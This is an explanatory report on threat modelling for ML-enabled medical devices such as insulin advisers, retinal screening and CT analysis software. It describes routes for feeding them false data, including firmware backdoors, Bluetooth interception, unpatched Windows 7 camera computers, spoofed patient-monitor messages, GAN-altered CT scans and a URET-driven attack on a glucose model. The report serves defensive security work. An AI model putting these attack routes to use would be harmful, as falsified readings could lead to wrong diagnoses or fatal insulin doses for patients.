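# Threat modelling for ML-enabled medical devices on connected hospital networks

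## What is an ML-enabled medical device connected to?

A medical device is ML-enabled when its output depends on a machine learning (ML) model, a program that developers fit to a large set of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such devices look for cancer in mammograms, detect irregular rhythms in heart recordings, mark suspicious tissue in endoscope video, and recommend insulin doses. Many take no measurements themselves but receive data from sensors, cameras, phones and image archives, often from other manufacturers, over links that the ML-enabled device's maker did not build and does not run. Anyone who can alter the data in transit can change the model's input. Threat modelling is the usual way to plan for such attacks, by setting out in a structured form what needs protection, who might attack it, by which routes, and what to do about it.

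The ML engine is the part of the device that runs the model. It may be in the device itself, on a phone, on a hospital server or in the cloud. A peripheral device is any equipment that supplies data to the ML engine or acts on its output. The data path is the chain of devices, links and software that a measurement passes through from the patient to the model.

Manufacturers sell ML-enabled devices in two forms. "Software as a medical device" is software alone, which the customer runs on an ordinary computer or phone. "Software in a medical device" is sold with the same company's hardware. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) give d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses, as an example of the first, and GI Genius, a module that helps doctors spot lesions during endoscopy, as an example of the second.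 Both depend on equipment that doesn't come with them, so the distinction matters less for security than it might seem. The d-Nav user has to supply a phone and a glucose meter. GI Genius comes with its own hardware but gets its images from an endoscope camera, which Mitra and colleagues count as third-party equipment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. None of the listed devices uses generative AI. Mitra and colleagues reported 1,016 entries for December 2024, with almost the same radiology share, so the list has grown by more than half in under two years.

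Some of that growth comes from the FDA adding devices retroactively. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) sorted the current entries by decision date and found 1,098 from 2024 or earlier. The FDA's list also misses some devices, because the agency compiles it by searching public summaries and classification codes for AI-related terms, which a manufacturer need not have used.

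Radiology's share of products is a poor guide to how people use these devices. Radiology software generally gets its images from systems that hospital staff maintain. Mitra and colleagues point out that most glucose managers and personal heart monitors are mobile products that patients use without continuous medical supervision.

### The six parts of the system

*SAM*, an October 2024 workshop paper by Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, derives a general layout from public descriptions of 20 FDA-cleared devices. The layout has six parts: the patient, a sensor, an interface device, the ML engine (which the paper calls the "ML controller"), an actuator and a medical practitioner.

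In an insulin delivery system, for example, the sensor measures the patient's blood glucose and sends the value to the interface device, typically a phone or computer. The interface device forwards the value to the ML engine, along with anything the patient has entered by hand. The ML engine computes an insulin dose and returns it to the interface device. A practitioner reads the dose and decides on a treatment. The actuator, an insulin pump, delivers the treatment, and the sensor's next reading reflects the resulting change in the patient's glucose.

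The layout is a loop, so an error in one reading can affect later readings. Hallajiyan and colleagues drew it this way for use with STPA-Sec, a method for modelling a system as control loops and identifying how an attacker could make them produce a harmful action.

Data travel between the parts by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or Ethernet, or a person types them in. The layout is a template, and analysts add or remove parts to match the product. For example, CardioLogs, which analyses heart recordings, has no actuator. Instead, a doctor reads its output and treats the patient. A single arrow on the drawing can also represent several machines and more than one company.

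### A glucose management system at home

A person with diabetes might wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that reports glucose about every five minutes, and use it with a phone app, a model in the cloud and an insulin pump. Hygieia's d-Nav can work roughly this way. The sensor's readings go to the glucose meter's cloud server, then to Hygieia's ML engine in another cloud. The patient can also type readings, meal times and sleep times into the app. The ML engine uses past and present values to recommend a dose, the app displays it, and the patient or a caregiver sets the pump. Mitra and colleagues add that the physician has a separate part of the software and that the ML engine can run on the phone instead of in the cloud.

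Here the patient does much of what the practitioner does in the six-part layout. The patient also assembled the system, perhaps without thinking of it as a system. The sensor, phone, home Wi-Fi router and pump may all come from different companies, and Hygieia makes none of them.

In this arrangement, a person still stands between the model and the pump, but in automated insulin delivery systems, software drives the pump directly. Mitra and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the systems then on the market did not use ML, although some used model-predictive control, an algorithm that forecasts glucose and chooses doses accordingly. Researchers expect model-predictive control to incorporate ML. Automated systems already combine parts from different manufacturers. Twiist, which the FDA approved in April 2025, uses a pump from Deka, a control algorithm from Tidepool and a FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus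 sensor.

### A retinal screening system in a clinic

Several ML-enabled devices check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA first authorised one of them, IDx-DR, in April 2018, according to Innolitics, whose website reproduces FDA clearance documents. The manufacturer's June 2022 summary for version 2.3, also on the Innolitics site, describes the data path in unusual detail.

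A member of staff takes two photographs of each retina with a fundus camera. The camera connects to a computer running IDx-DR Client, a program that guides the operator and sends the images to a server in a secure data centre. That server passes them to the analysis software, which runs on separate machines in the same building and needs only the images. The result returns by the same route and is one of three: refer the patient to an eye specialist, screen again in 12 months, or image quality insufficient.

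Of the six parts, the camera is the sensor, the clinic's computer is the interface device and the analysis software is the ML engine. There is no actuator, and the clinician acts on the result. The device is still autonomous, in that no specialist has to read the photographs first.

The summary specifies a Topcon NW400 camera, but Mitra and colleagues list a Topcon NW200 that comes packaged with its own PC. This discrepancy matters because a security analysis depends on the exact model. EyeArt, a competing system with a similar client and server, works with either a Canon or a Topcon camera, according to Innolitics.

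The manufacturer tested version 2.3 on stored images from 850 people. Where the software gave a result, it flagged 87.7% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.1% of those who did not. Even without an attack, it wrongly clears about one affected patient in eight, so a single wrong result is no sign of tampering.

### The hospital's own systems

In a hospital, the data path usually runs through shared infrastructure. The second product that Hallajiyan and colleagues examined was ABMD, HeartLung's software for measuring bone density from CT scans. Its data path includes three common pieces of shared infrastructure.

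The scans travel as DICOM files. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and a standard way of sending them between machines. A DICOM file contains the image and a header, which records details such as the patient's identity, the time of the scan and the scanner's settings.

The CT scanner sends its images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The PACS stores scans and supplies them to viewing stations and analysis software, so many machines need access to it.

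The scans go from the PACS to a gateway, a computer that moves data between systems or networks and often changes its form. ABMD's gateway removes the patient's identity from each file before the file goes to HeartLung's cloud. The software retrieves the scan from there, and its report appears on a web portal for the practitioner and in an app on the patient's phone.

Hospital systems often exchange information other than images as HL7 messages. HL7 is a family of standards for exchanging data such as admissions, test orders and laboratory results. It allows computers from different vendors, such as one in a laboratory and one on a ward, to use the same data.

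Much of this information ends up in the patient record, the hospital's database of each person's history, medicines and results. An ML engine may take its inputs from the record and may also write its output there. Clinicians who never saw the original scan can then read the model's estimate.

### False data, vulnerabilities and CVE records

False data injection means inserting or altering data on the data path so that the model receives data that differs from what was measured. Suppose a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures a glucose level of 90 and the ML engine receives 250. The model may work as its developers intended and still recommend far too much insulin. An attacker who controls a peripheral device can do this without access to the ML engine.

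An evasion attack is false data injection at the time of use, with inputs chosen to make a trained model err. This choice of input distinguishes it from cruder tampering, such as replacing one patient's retinal photograph with another's, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. In an evasion attack, someone might instead alter the right patient's photograph, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's output changes from "refer" to "screen again in 12 months".

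Data poisoning happens earlier than evasion, when developers train or retrain the model. The attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by labelling diseased retinas as healthy, and the model then makes the same error in use. Poisoning can affect many patients whose own data nobody has altered, whereas an attacker using evasion has to act each time they want a wrong answer. Mitra and colleagues note that draft FDA guidance from 2025 lists both as risks for AI-enabled devices.

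A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a communication protocol that an attacker could use. It may exist for years before anyone exploits it, if anyone ever does. When researchers or vendors report a vulnerability publicly, it normally receives a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which is maintained by the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit. The record has an identifying number and describes the flaw and the products it affects.

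Much of the research on device security relies on CVE records, which cover only flaws that somebody has found and reported. A typical record describes a component, such as a network driver or a version of a phone's operating system, and does not mention the medical ML model that may be several steps further along the data path. Someone has to work out how the two are connected separately for each system.

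### The four questions of threat modelling

Threat modelling gives that work a structure. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), follows four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack. The FDA funded the playbook, but it is not official FDA guidance. It applies the questions to a fictional ankle monitor that patients wear at night so that software can estimate their risk of a stroke.

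Answering "What are we working on?" requires a drawing of the system. The playbook's main tool is the data flow diagram, which shows running programs, data stores, the flows between them, and the people and equipment outside the manufacturer's control. Even the simplest diagram of the ankle monitor shows that it has no direct connection to the cloud service, so every reading passes through the patient's own phone. A fuller version adds the clinician's computer and the app store.

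Analysts then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data pass between parts of a system that different parties control or that have different levels of protection. MITRE and MDIC say there is no single correct way to draw them. In their example, the boundaries separate what the manufacturer controls from what it does not, so the phone falls outside. In the glucose system, one boundary would fall between the meter's cloud server and Hygieia's ML engine.

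To answer "What can go wrong?", modellers search the drawing for threats, especially where data cross a trust boundary. Someone might alter a glucose reading on its way between the two clouds, or pair a different sensor with the patient's account. Accidents count too, and one of the playbook's examples is a cleaning crew that unplugs a device in the middle of a transaction.

The playbook describes four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A manufacturer can eliminate a threat by removing a connection that nobody needs, or mitigate one by having the ML engine check where each reading came from. It can accept a threat by deciding, preferably in writing, that the remaining risk is tolerable. It can also transfer a threat by making another party responsible, as when it relies on the clinic to secure the computer beside the camera.

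To answer "Did we do a good job?", the analysts check whether the drawing matches the real system and whether every threat has a response. MITRE and MDIC expect teams to move back and forth among the questions, because manufacturers patch and extend their products and researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities. With a system like the glucose manager, a patient can also change the answer to the first question by buying a new phone or switching to another brand of sensor, and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

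## How can a compromised device feed false data to the model?

An attacker can alter data at any stage between the patient and the ML engine, but the access required depends on the stage. Interfering with a sensor requires being near it, while tampering with messages between hospital machines requires a connection to the hospital's network. A few attacks can be carried out from anywhere over the internet.

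For a handful of attack routes, researchers have changed data on real medical equipment. For most of the others, the evidence is a CVE record for a component and an inference that an attacker could use the flaw to reach the model. The inference may be sound, but a flaw that lets an attacker crash a camera doesn't necessarily let them replace its picture.

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest collection of inferred routes, covering 20 FDA-authorised devices in 13 medical fields. The team used manufacturers' public documents to list the sensors, operating systems and links that each device works with. They then searched research papers and vulnerability databases for at least one flaw that might let an attacker eavesdrop or inject data, and marked each flaw as usable locally or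 remotely. Mitra and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a revised list of 15 devices in 2025. Neither team tested the flaws on the devices themselves.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nearby | Interference studied on vehicle cameras and glucose meters |
| Sensor firmware | Varies with the device | Unsafe firmware found in a patient monitor in 2025, with no reports of falsified readings |
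| Wireless link | Within radio range | Flaws known, but their use against an ML-enabled device assumed |
| Phone, router or gateway | Often remote | Inferred from CVE records |
| Computer sold with a camera | Local or remote (ratings conflict) | Inferred from a CVE record |
| Hospital protocol | On the same network | Demonstrated on patient monitoring equipment in 2018 |
| Imaging network and archive | Physical access or the hospital network, remote if the archive is exposed | Demonstrated on a working hospital's CT scanner in 2019 |
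| Cloud interface | Remote | Inferred from a CVE record |

### The sensor and its firmware

The data path begins with a physical signal, and an attacker who changes that signal needs no access to any software. Oxehealth Vital Signs estimates a resting patient's pulse and breathing rate from video. Elnawawy and colleagues warn that someone could aim infrared light at the camera, which would affect infrared-sensitive cameras of every brand. The attacker would have to be within range of the lens, so would probably be an insider or an intruder. However, the warning is based on a 2021 study of autonomous vehicle cameras, and misleading a model that detects the small movements of breathing is a different and perhaps harder task.

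The same paper suggests that electromagnetic radiation could disturb glucose meters. It cites a 2014 study which found that mobile phones made home meters less accurate. This is evidence of error but not of an attack, because someone who wanted the model to recommend a dangerous insulin dose would have to push the reading far enough in a chosen direction.

An attacker who replaces a sensor's firmware, the software built into it, gains more control and can choose what the sensor reports. The rest of the data path will carry those values like any others. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of healthcare networks by Dupont and colleagues as evidence that some commercial glucose meters have firmware flaws that could let an attacker change readings.

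A better-known case is the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that other companies also sell under their own names. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that its firmware contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to take control. The monitor could fetch files from an internet address written into the firmware and run them unchecked, and it also sent patient data to that address. CISA traced the address to a university rather than a medical device company. The FDA issued its own warning the same day and said it knew of no related injuries or security incidents.

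The security company Claroty examined the firmware and thought the backdoor was more likely to be the result of insecure design than a deliberate trap, because the manufacturer's manual tells hospitals to assign the same address to their own central monitoring computer. Both sides of the dispute regarded the monitor as unsafe. An attacker who controls a machine at that address might be able to install software on the monitor and use it to choose the vital signs that the monitor reports.

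### The wireless link

Many glucose sensors send their readings to a phone over Bluetooth. An attacker who can intercept the link may be able to change a reading before the phone receives it, but has to be within radio range of the patient.

In the scenario for Elnawawy and colleagues' main experiment, an attacker uses published Bluetooth flaws to alter readings from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). In the abstract, they call this a demonstration of an attack on a glucose monitoring system, but they used no Bluetooth equipment. They took recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes, changed the CGM values and fed them to a publicly available prediction model, which often misidentified normal or low glucose as high. They assumed that an attacker could deliver false readings and tested how the model responded to them.

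The assumption is reasonable because other researchers have broken Bluetooth's protections, but someone would still have to break them on a particular sensor and app. According to the paper, nobody had reported a real attack on such a system by 2024. Mitra and colleagues later found a published attack on a system similar to the One Drop glucose monitor, in which the attacker alters mealtime readings by compromising the radio link between meter and controller.

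Heart monitors have a comparable weakness. For CardioLogs, the software that analyses heart recordings, both lists include a flaw in Conexus, a radio protocol that Medtronic uses in cardiac equipment. The attacker must also be nearby to exploit this flaw. It affects only Medtronic's products, so a CardioLogs user with another company's monitor would not have it.

### Phones, routers and gateways

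An attacker can conveniently alter readings on a phone that forwards them to an ML engine. The attacker may not have to be near the patient, because malicious software can reach a phone over the internet. Mitra and colleagues list a 2024 Android vulnerability as a possible way into both d-Nav and the Dario glucose system.

Read access to the phone can help an attacker who alters data elsewhere. In the glucose scenario, the attacker changes only the CGM readings but uses the phone to see the patient's meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results. This helps the attacker choose false readings that fit the patient's day and that the ML engine will accept. A phone flaw that exposes data without allowing changes might therefore be underestimated if it is assessed separately from a weakness in the glucose sensor.

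For d-Nav, Mitra and colleagues found possible weaknesses at five places:

- a compatible glucose meter
- the Wi-Fi link between the meter and its cloud server
- the connection from that server to the ML engine
- the Wi-Fi link between the phone and the ML engine
- the phone's Android operating system

The list is useful as a set of places to check, but the evidence behind it varies. Its source for the connection between the meter's server and the ML engine is a security company's report on six flaws in D-Link home routers. When the ML engine runs in the cloud, data sent from one company's server to another's would not normally go through the patient's router. It might if the engine runs on the patient's phone and the patient owns one of the affected routers.

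In a hospital, the corresponding machine may be an imaging gateway. The gateway for ABMD, the bone density software, already edits each CT file to remove the patient's identity. An attacker who controlled the gateway could change the image at the same time, and the cloud service would still receive the file from the expected source.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack on ABMD's gateway, and the available CVE matches are weak. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that matches CVE records to the parts of a medical device and uses language models to write attack scenarios. The paper's sample scenario for ABMD's Ethernet connection relies on CVE-2023-1670, a flaw in a Linux driver for Xircom PC cards, which are network adapters for 1990s laptops. A modern imaging gateway is unlikely to contain such a card.

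### The retinal camera and its Windows 7 computer

The most detailed example of an attack route through equipment not usually thought of as a sensor involves IDx-DR, the retinal screening software. Elnawawy and colleagues list its camera as the Topcon NW200. They found no known vulnerabilities in the camera itself, but they report that it comes with a computer running Windows 7, which has many. An attacker who installed malicious software on that computer could alter the photographs before IDx-DR received them.

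The manufacturer's 2022 summary on the Innolitics site mentions malware, denial of service and data integrity, and describes controls for each. But it gives primary responsibility for cybersecurity to IDx-DR Service, the software on the server in the data centre. Photographs pass through the clinic's computer before they reach that server. If someone alters a photograph there, the server receives what looks like an ordinary submission from a genuine clinic. Elnawawy and colleagues criticise the assessment for covering the software but not the camera.

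The chosen vulnerability, CVE-2019-5921, dates from March 2019 and has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Windows programs load some of their code from separate library files, and this flaw can lead Windows 7 to load a malicious file instead of the right one.

Sources conflict on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely. The 2024 paper marks it as remotely exploitable, but Aqua Security's *CVE-2019-5921* (2019) gives two conflicting ratings. The older version of the standard scoring system rates the flaw as exploitable over a network, while the newer version rates the attack as local and dependent on an action by the computer's user. Both ratings may describe the same attack, since an attacker could email a malicious file from another country and wait for someone at the clinic to open it. Either way, the ratings do not support the idea that an outsider could take over the computer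 without help from someone inside.

According to Elnawawy and colleagues, Microsoft chose not to issue a patch because it expected most users to move to Windows 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-5921* (2019) likewise lists no vendor fix, and shows that the flaw is not in the US catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

Windows 7 has had worse flaws, including CVE-2019-0708 (BlueKeep), which lets an attacker take over an unpatched computer through its remote desktop service without logging in. Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, so the danger depends on whether the clinic installed it. *SAMD* uses BlueKeep in its sample scenario for IDx-DR but mistakenly lists it under Linux. For an unpatched Windows 7 computer beside a camera, BlueKeep would be a more plausible way to attack it remotely than the flaw in the 2024 paper.

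The mismatch between camera models also weakens the case. The manufacturer's summary specifies the NW400, and the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) named the same model when the first version came out. The NW200 is an older camera. FDA's *Topcon TRC-NW200 510(k) Summary* (2004) predates Windows 7 by five years, so the earliest units must have shipped with a different operating system, if they shipped with a computer at all.

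The published case therefore doesn't establish that any clinic runs IDx-DR beside a Windows 7 computer. The general route is still plausible because the NW400 also needs a clinic computer. That computer's safety depends on its operating system and on who updates it, neither of which can be inferred from the camera's model number. An FDA clearance document shows that AEYE-DS, another company's retinal screening software, also works with the NW400, so one badly maintained computer could affect more than one screening model.

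Another weakness of the 2024 paper is that it cites research on gradient inversion as the attack on the model. Gradient inversion reconstructs private training images, which would not change anyone's diagnosis. In 2025, Mitra and colleagues replaced this with research on altering images so that medical classifiers make errors, which fits the case much better.

*SAMD* extends the analysis of IDx-DR and uses the correct camera. After checking the tool's output by hand, Hallajiyan and colleagues judged 17 CVE records usable for false data injection against IDx-DR, the most for any of their five devices. In one scenario, the attacker enters the clinic's network, perhaps through phishing, and exploits a 2025 flaw in Sante DICOM Viewer Pro, a medical image viewer. The attacker then changes the exposure of the photographs so that IDx-DR misjudges the severity of the disease.

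A language model wrote this scenario, and nobody carried it out. The manufacturer's description of the data path includes no DICOM viewer, so the attack could work only at a clinic that had added one between the camera and IDx-DR Client. The researchers used two other language models as judges, which accepted 76.5% of the IDx-DR scenarios and all the scenarios for the other four devices.

### Patient monitors and protocols that trust any sender

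The evidence for tampering with messages inside a hospital is stronger. A bedside monitor usually sends its readings to a central station, where one person can watch many patients. *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds*, published in 2018 by the security company McAfee, describes how the company's researchers falsified those readings.

The researchers bought a monitor and a compatible central station on eBay. Both dated from about 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used the same models. An electrocardiogram simulator costing less than $100 stood in for the patient. The machines communicated through an obscure protocol called Rwhat. Threatpost (2018) reported that the protocol had neither encryption nor authentication, so the receiving machine could not check who had sent a message. The messages also contained the patient's name, date of birth, room and bed number in readable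 form.

The researchers first tried to replace the monitor. Replaying recorded messages failed at first because the central station accepted data only after a particular exchange of messages. Once they worked out that exchange, they could use a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to pose as the monitor and report a steady heart rate of 80 beats per minute. The switch caused a brief loss of signal. Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised the team, thought staff would probably ignore it because electrodes often come loose when patients move or change clothes.

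In the second test, the researchers left the real monitor connected. They diverted its messages to their own computer, which sent altered ones to the central station. The station then showed a heart rate of 180 while the bedside monitor still showed the correct rate.

The attacker must be on the same network as the equipment and understand the protocol, which took the researcher a couple of months to learn. The false values must also look believable. A nurse at the bedside could notice the mismatch, but Nordeck explained that a doctor investigating an intermittent rhythm would typically ask for a printout from the central station, which would contain the false data. The patient might then receive drugs for a heart problem they don't have.

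The test did not involve machine learning, but an ML engine that took vital signs from the same messages would also receive the false values. The correct number on the bedside screen would help only if someone compared it with the value the engine received. The equipment was already old in 2018, so the result is weak evidence about newer monitors that encrypt their messages. The Contec warning seven years later concerned a different weakness in the same type of device, involving firmware and data sent to an outside address.

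### CT scans and the image archive

The most complete demonstration is *CT-GAN* (2019), in which Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reach CT scans inside a hospital and whether altered scans would fool the people and software that read them.

Researchers carried out a covert penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) at a working hospital. They connected their own device to a CT scanner's network link and used it to intercept and alter scans leaving the scanner. This route requires someone to enter the building and reach the equipment.

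The researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to alter scans convincingly. In a GAN, one neural network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. The researchers trained one GAN on examples of lung cancer to add tumours, and another on healthy tissue to remove them. The software changes only a small block of the scan, because a full scan can contain more than 157 million pixels, far more than the GANs of the time could handle.

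CT-GAN adds a tumour by filling in a block of the scan to match its surroundings. Pasting in a tumour from another patient would be simpler, but it might not join the surrounding anatomy naturally. CT scanners also leave distinctive patterns of noise in their images, and a radiologist might notice a mismatch. CT-GAN takes milliseconds and needs no human operator, so it could run as malware on an imaging network with no internet connection once someone had installed it.

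The researchers then hired three radiologists to read 100 scans, 70 altered and 30 genuine. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) gives the radiologists' experience as two, five and seven years. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and judged 94% of the patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans to be healthy.

The radiologists did better once the researchers told them about the attack, but they still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. Removed tumours were probably harder to detect because they left only normal-looking tissue, whereas an added tumour gave a suspicious reader something to examine.

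A screening model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar competition in lung cancer diagnosis, misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. Mirsky and colleagues describe their method as an effective adversarial attack on machine learning. It differs from the usual evasion attack because the GANs learned to produce realistic anatomy and did not train against the screening model. The altered scans look like real scans of people with or without cancer, so a more accurate model might misdiagnose them just as often.

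The study included only three radiologists, its scans covered only lung cancer, and the hospital test showed access to only one scanner. Still, both the tampering and the access were carried out in practice, which is not true of most routes in the table. Seven years later, *SAMD* lists GAN-based tampering as the relevant attack for ABMD, which also reads CT scans, but does not test the attack on that product.

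An attacker might target the PACS, the hospital's image archive, rather than a single scanner. Some hospitals connect their PACS to the internet so that staff can view images elsewhere. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, and found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed. An exposed server isn't necessarily open to tampering, but Mirsky and colleagues cite a McAfee researcher who used such web portals to view and modify a patient's scan.

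When the PACS has no direct internet connection, an attacker has to go through the hospital's internal network, enter the building, deceive a member of staff or be an employee. Mitra and colleagues identify the PACS as the way into MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They cite a 2017 CVE record and mark it as remotely exploitable. Like most entries on their list, this one matches a product to a record and does not show that anyone has altered a mammogram on its way to MammoScreen.

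### The cloud interface

Many devices send data to the ML engine through an application programming interface (API), the part of a cloud service that accepts requests from other software. An attacker who could send requests in a patient's name might submit false readings without touching the patient's sensor or phone. The attacker would not need to be nearby, because the API has to be reachable over the internet.

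There is little published evidence for this route. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues noted that d-Nav and the diabetes app WellDoc BlueStar used cloud APIs, but they found no known flaw in the sensors that supply them. The 2025 list adds a vulnerability for BlueStar's interface, CVE-2020-8933. This flaw is in software that manages logins on Google's cloud machines. It lets someone who already has a limited login gain full control, so an outsider would first need another way in. BlueStar is exposed only if its service runs on an affected machine.

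### False readings and footholds

A compromised device can generate false data itself, as when an attacker alters the firmware of a glucose sensor. The phone and ML engine are already set up to receive the sensor's readings, so the attacker needs no second flaw to deliver the false ones. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the data are false before they leave the sensor.

An internet-connected thermostat or door lock sends no data to the model, but if it shares a network with medical equipment, an attacker who compromises it can use it as a foothold to reach other machines. Mitra and colleagues warn that any third-party medical or Internet of Things device on a hospital network could serve this purpose. The attacker still has to find a weakness on the data path. In McAfee's test, the researchers' computer started with the network access that a foothold would provide, and the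 attack succeeded because the central station accepted unverified messages. Network access would not have been enough if the station had checked the sender.

Depending on what it connects to, the same product can feed false data to the model directly or only help an attacker reach other systems. For Oxehealth Vital Signs, Elnawawy and colleagues cite a remotely exploitable flaw in Sony's IPELA E series network cameras. An attacker who controls one of these cameras may be able to replace the model's video directly if the camera films a patient and supplies the model. A camera that films the car park can only help the attacker reach something else. Analysts need a drawing of what each camera connects to, as well as a list of vulnerable products, to tell these cases apart.

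How long the attacker controls the device also matters. One false reading can be enough for an evasion attack, but data poisoning usually takes many altered examples. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that hospital sensors often serve many patients and that some manufacturers retrain their models on recent data. A shared camera that stays compromised for months could therefore corrupt the next version of a model.

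## What can false data make the model do?

Once an attacker can alter a reading, the danger to the patient depends on how the model responds. Elnawawy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a model that predicts blood glucose. For one of their six patients, false fasting readings made the model predict high glucose every time the true level was normal or low.

An app that relied on such a prediction would recommend insulin to someone who should not take any. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and an overdose can kill within hours, while too little insulin takes days to kill. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) adds that nothing can remove insulin from the body after a pump has delivered it. An attacker who wants to cause harm quickly therefore has a reason to raise the readings rather than lower them.

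### The glucose experiment

Elnawawy and colleagues had the commercial insulin advice app DreaMed Advisor Pro in mind, but its manufacturer keeps the model confidential, so they used a model published by other researchers as a stand-in. The stand-in is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a kind of neural network designed for sequences such as a day of glucose readings. It is bidirectional, meaning it processes each sequence both forwards and backwards. It predicts a patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from their recent glucose readings, insulin doses and meals. The insulin app d-Nav also uses an LSTM, but the experiment did not involve d-Nav or any other product on sale.

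The patient data came from OhioT1DM, which *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* (2025) describes as the reference dataset for comparing glucose forecasts. It covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes, who each wore an insulin pump and a CGM for eight weeks. According to *Artificial Pancreas*, a review of methods for detecting meals, they also wore fitness bands and used a phone app to report events in their daily lives.

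The experiment used data from the six people whose data was released in 2020. *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes* lists them as five men and one woman, the youngest in the 20–40 age band and the oldest in the 60–80 band. Each person contributed about 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing. Each had a separate model, and a seventh model was trained on data from all six.

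The researchers chose the false readings using URET, a tool for testing how easily a model can be misled. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that most earlier methods were designed for images, whose pixels can be changed independently and by tiny amounts. Changes to other kinds of data have to follow rules. For example, a file must still work afterwards, and the values in a patient's record must be consistent with each other. URET takes a genuine input and a list of permitted changes, then searches for a sequence of those changes that makes the model err. The user decides which values the tool may alter and sets limits on them.

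Here, URET could alter only the CGM readings. The imagined attacker could read the patient's other data through the phone but not change them. The altered readings had to stay between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the patient was fasting, and between 180 and 499 after a meal. The lower limits are the researchers' thresholds for high glucose, and the upper limit is the highest reading in OhioT1DM.

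The paper describes this as a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model's internal structure. That term makes the attack sound easier than it is, because URET ranks possible changes by their effect on the model's error. The attacker therefore still needs to test readings on the model or a good copy of it. Someone who had only intercepted a patient's Bluetooth link would not necessarily have access to either.

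### How often the attack worked

Without an attack, the models had a root mean square error of about 18.3 mg/dL. This is a type of average that gives large errors more weight by squaring each error first. The false readings increased the error of all seven models.

For a patient, it matters more whether the error changes the diagnosis. The table shows how often the attack made a model predict high glucose for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

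| True glucose | Situation | Hardest patient | Easiest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The after-meal attack caused larger numerical errors but changed the diagnosis less often. Its higher false readings pushed the predictions further from the truth, but a prediction had to pass 180 to count as high after a meal, compared with 125 for a fasting patient. Elnawawy and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when it has to change the reading less. A true reading of 70 has to rise by at least 55 to reach the high range for a fasting patient, and by at least 110 to reach it after a meal. Changes that large don't fit the paper's definition of an evasion attack, which refers to "slight perturbations".

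The differences between patients are large, and the reason is uncertain. In 2024, the researchers suggested that some patients had richer histories, which had produced more robust models. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, then repeated the attack on the other six people in OhioT1DM. They found that the patients who were harder to attack tended to have a higher ratio of normal to abnormal readings. Perhaps a model trained on someone whose glucose is mostly normal learns that high readings soon come down. If the patient's glucose is often high, a false high reading would not look unusual. But this is a correlation among 12 people, and nobody has tested what causes it.

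How vulnerable a patient seems also depends on the measure. In the first experiment, one patient was the hardest to attack when their glucose was low, yet the 2025 analysis put the same person in the more vulnerable group. That analysis multiplied the squared change in each prediction by a weight for how dangerous the mistake was. The weight was 64 for predicting high glucose when the true level was low, 32 for predicting high when it was normal, and 16 for predicting normal when it was low. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists.

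### Would a simpler system have made the same mistake?

Every false reading in the experiment was in the high range, so a doctor reading the same numbers from a paper chart would also think the patient had high glucose. A program with no machine learning that suggested insulin whenever a reading passed 180 would also suggest insulin for these readings.

The LSTM sometimes did better than a simple forecast that assumes a patient's glucose will stay at its latest reading. That forecast would be wrong every time the reading was false. For the patient who was hardest to attack when their glucose was low, the LSTM was wrong in only 28% of after-meal cases. Its inputs also included meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results that the attacker had not changed, and these may have kept some of its predictions down.

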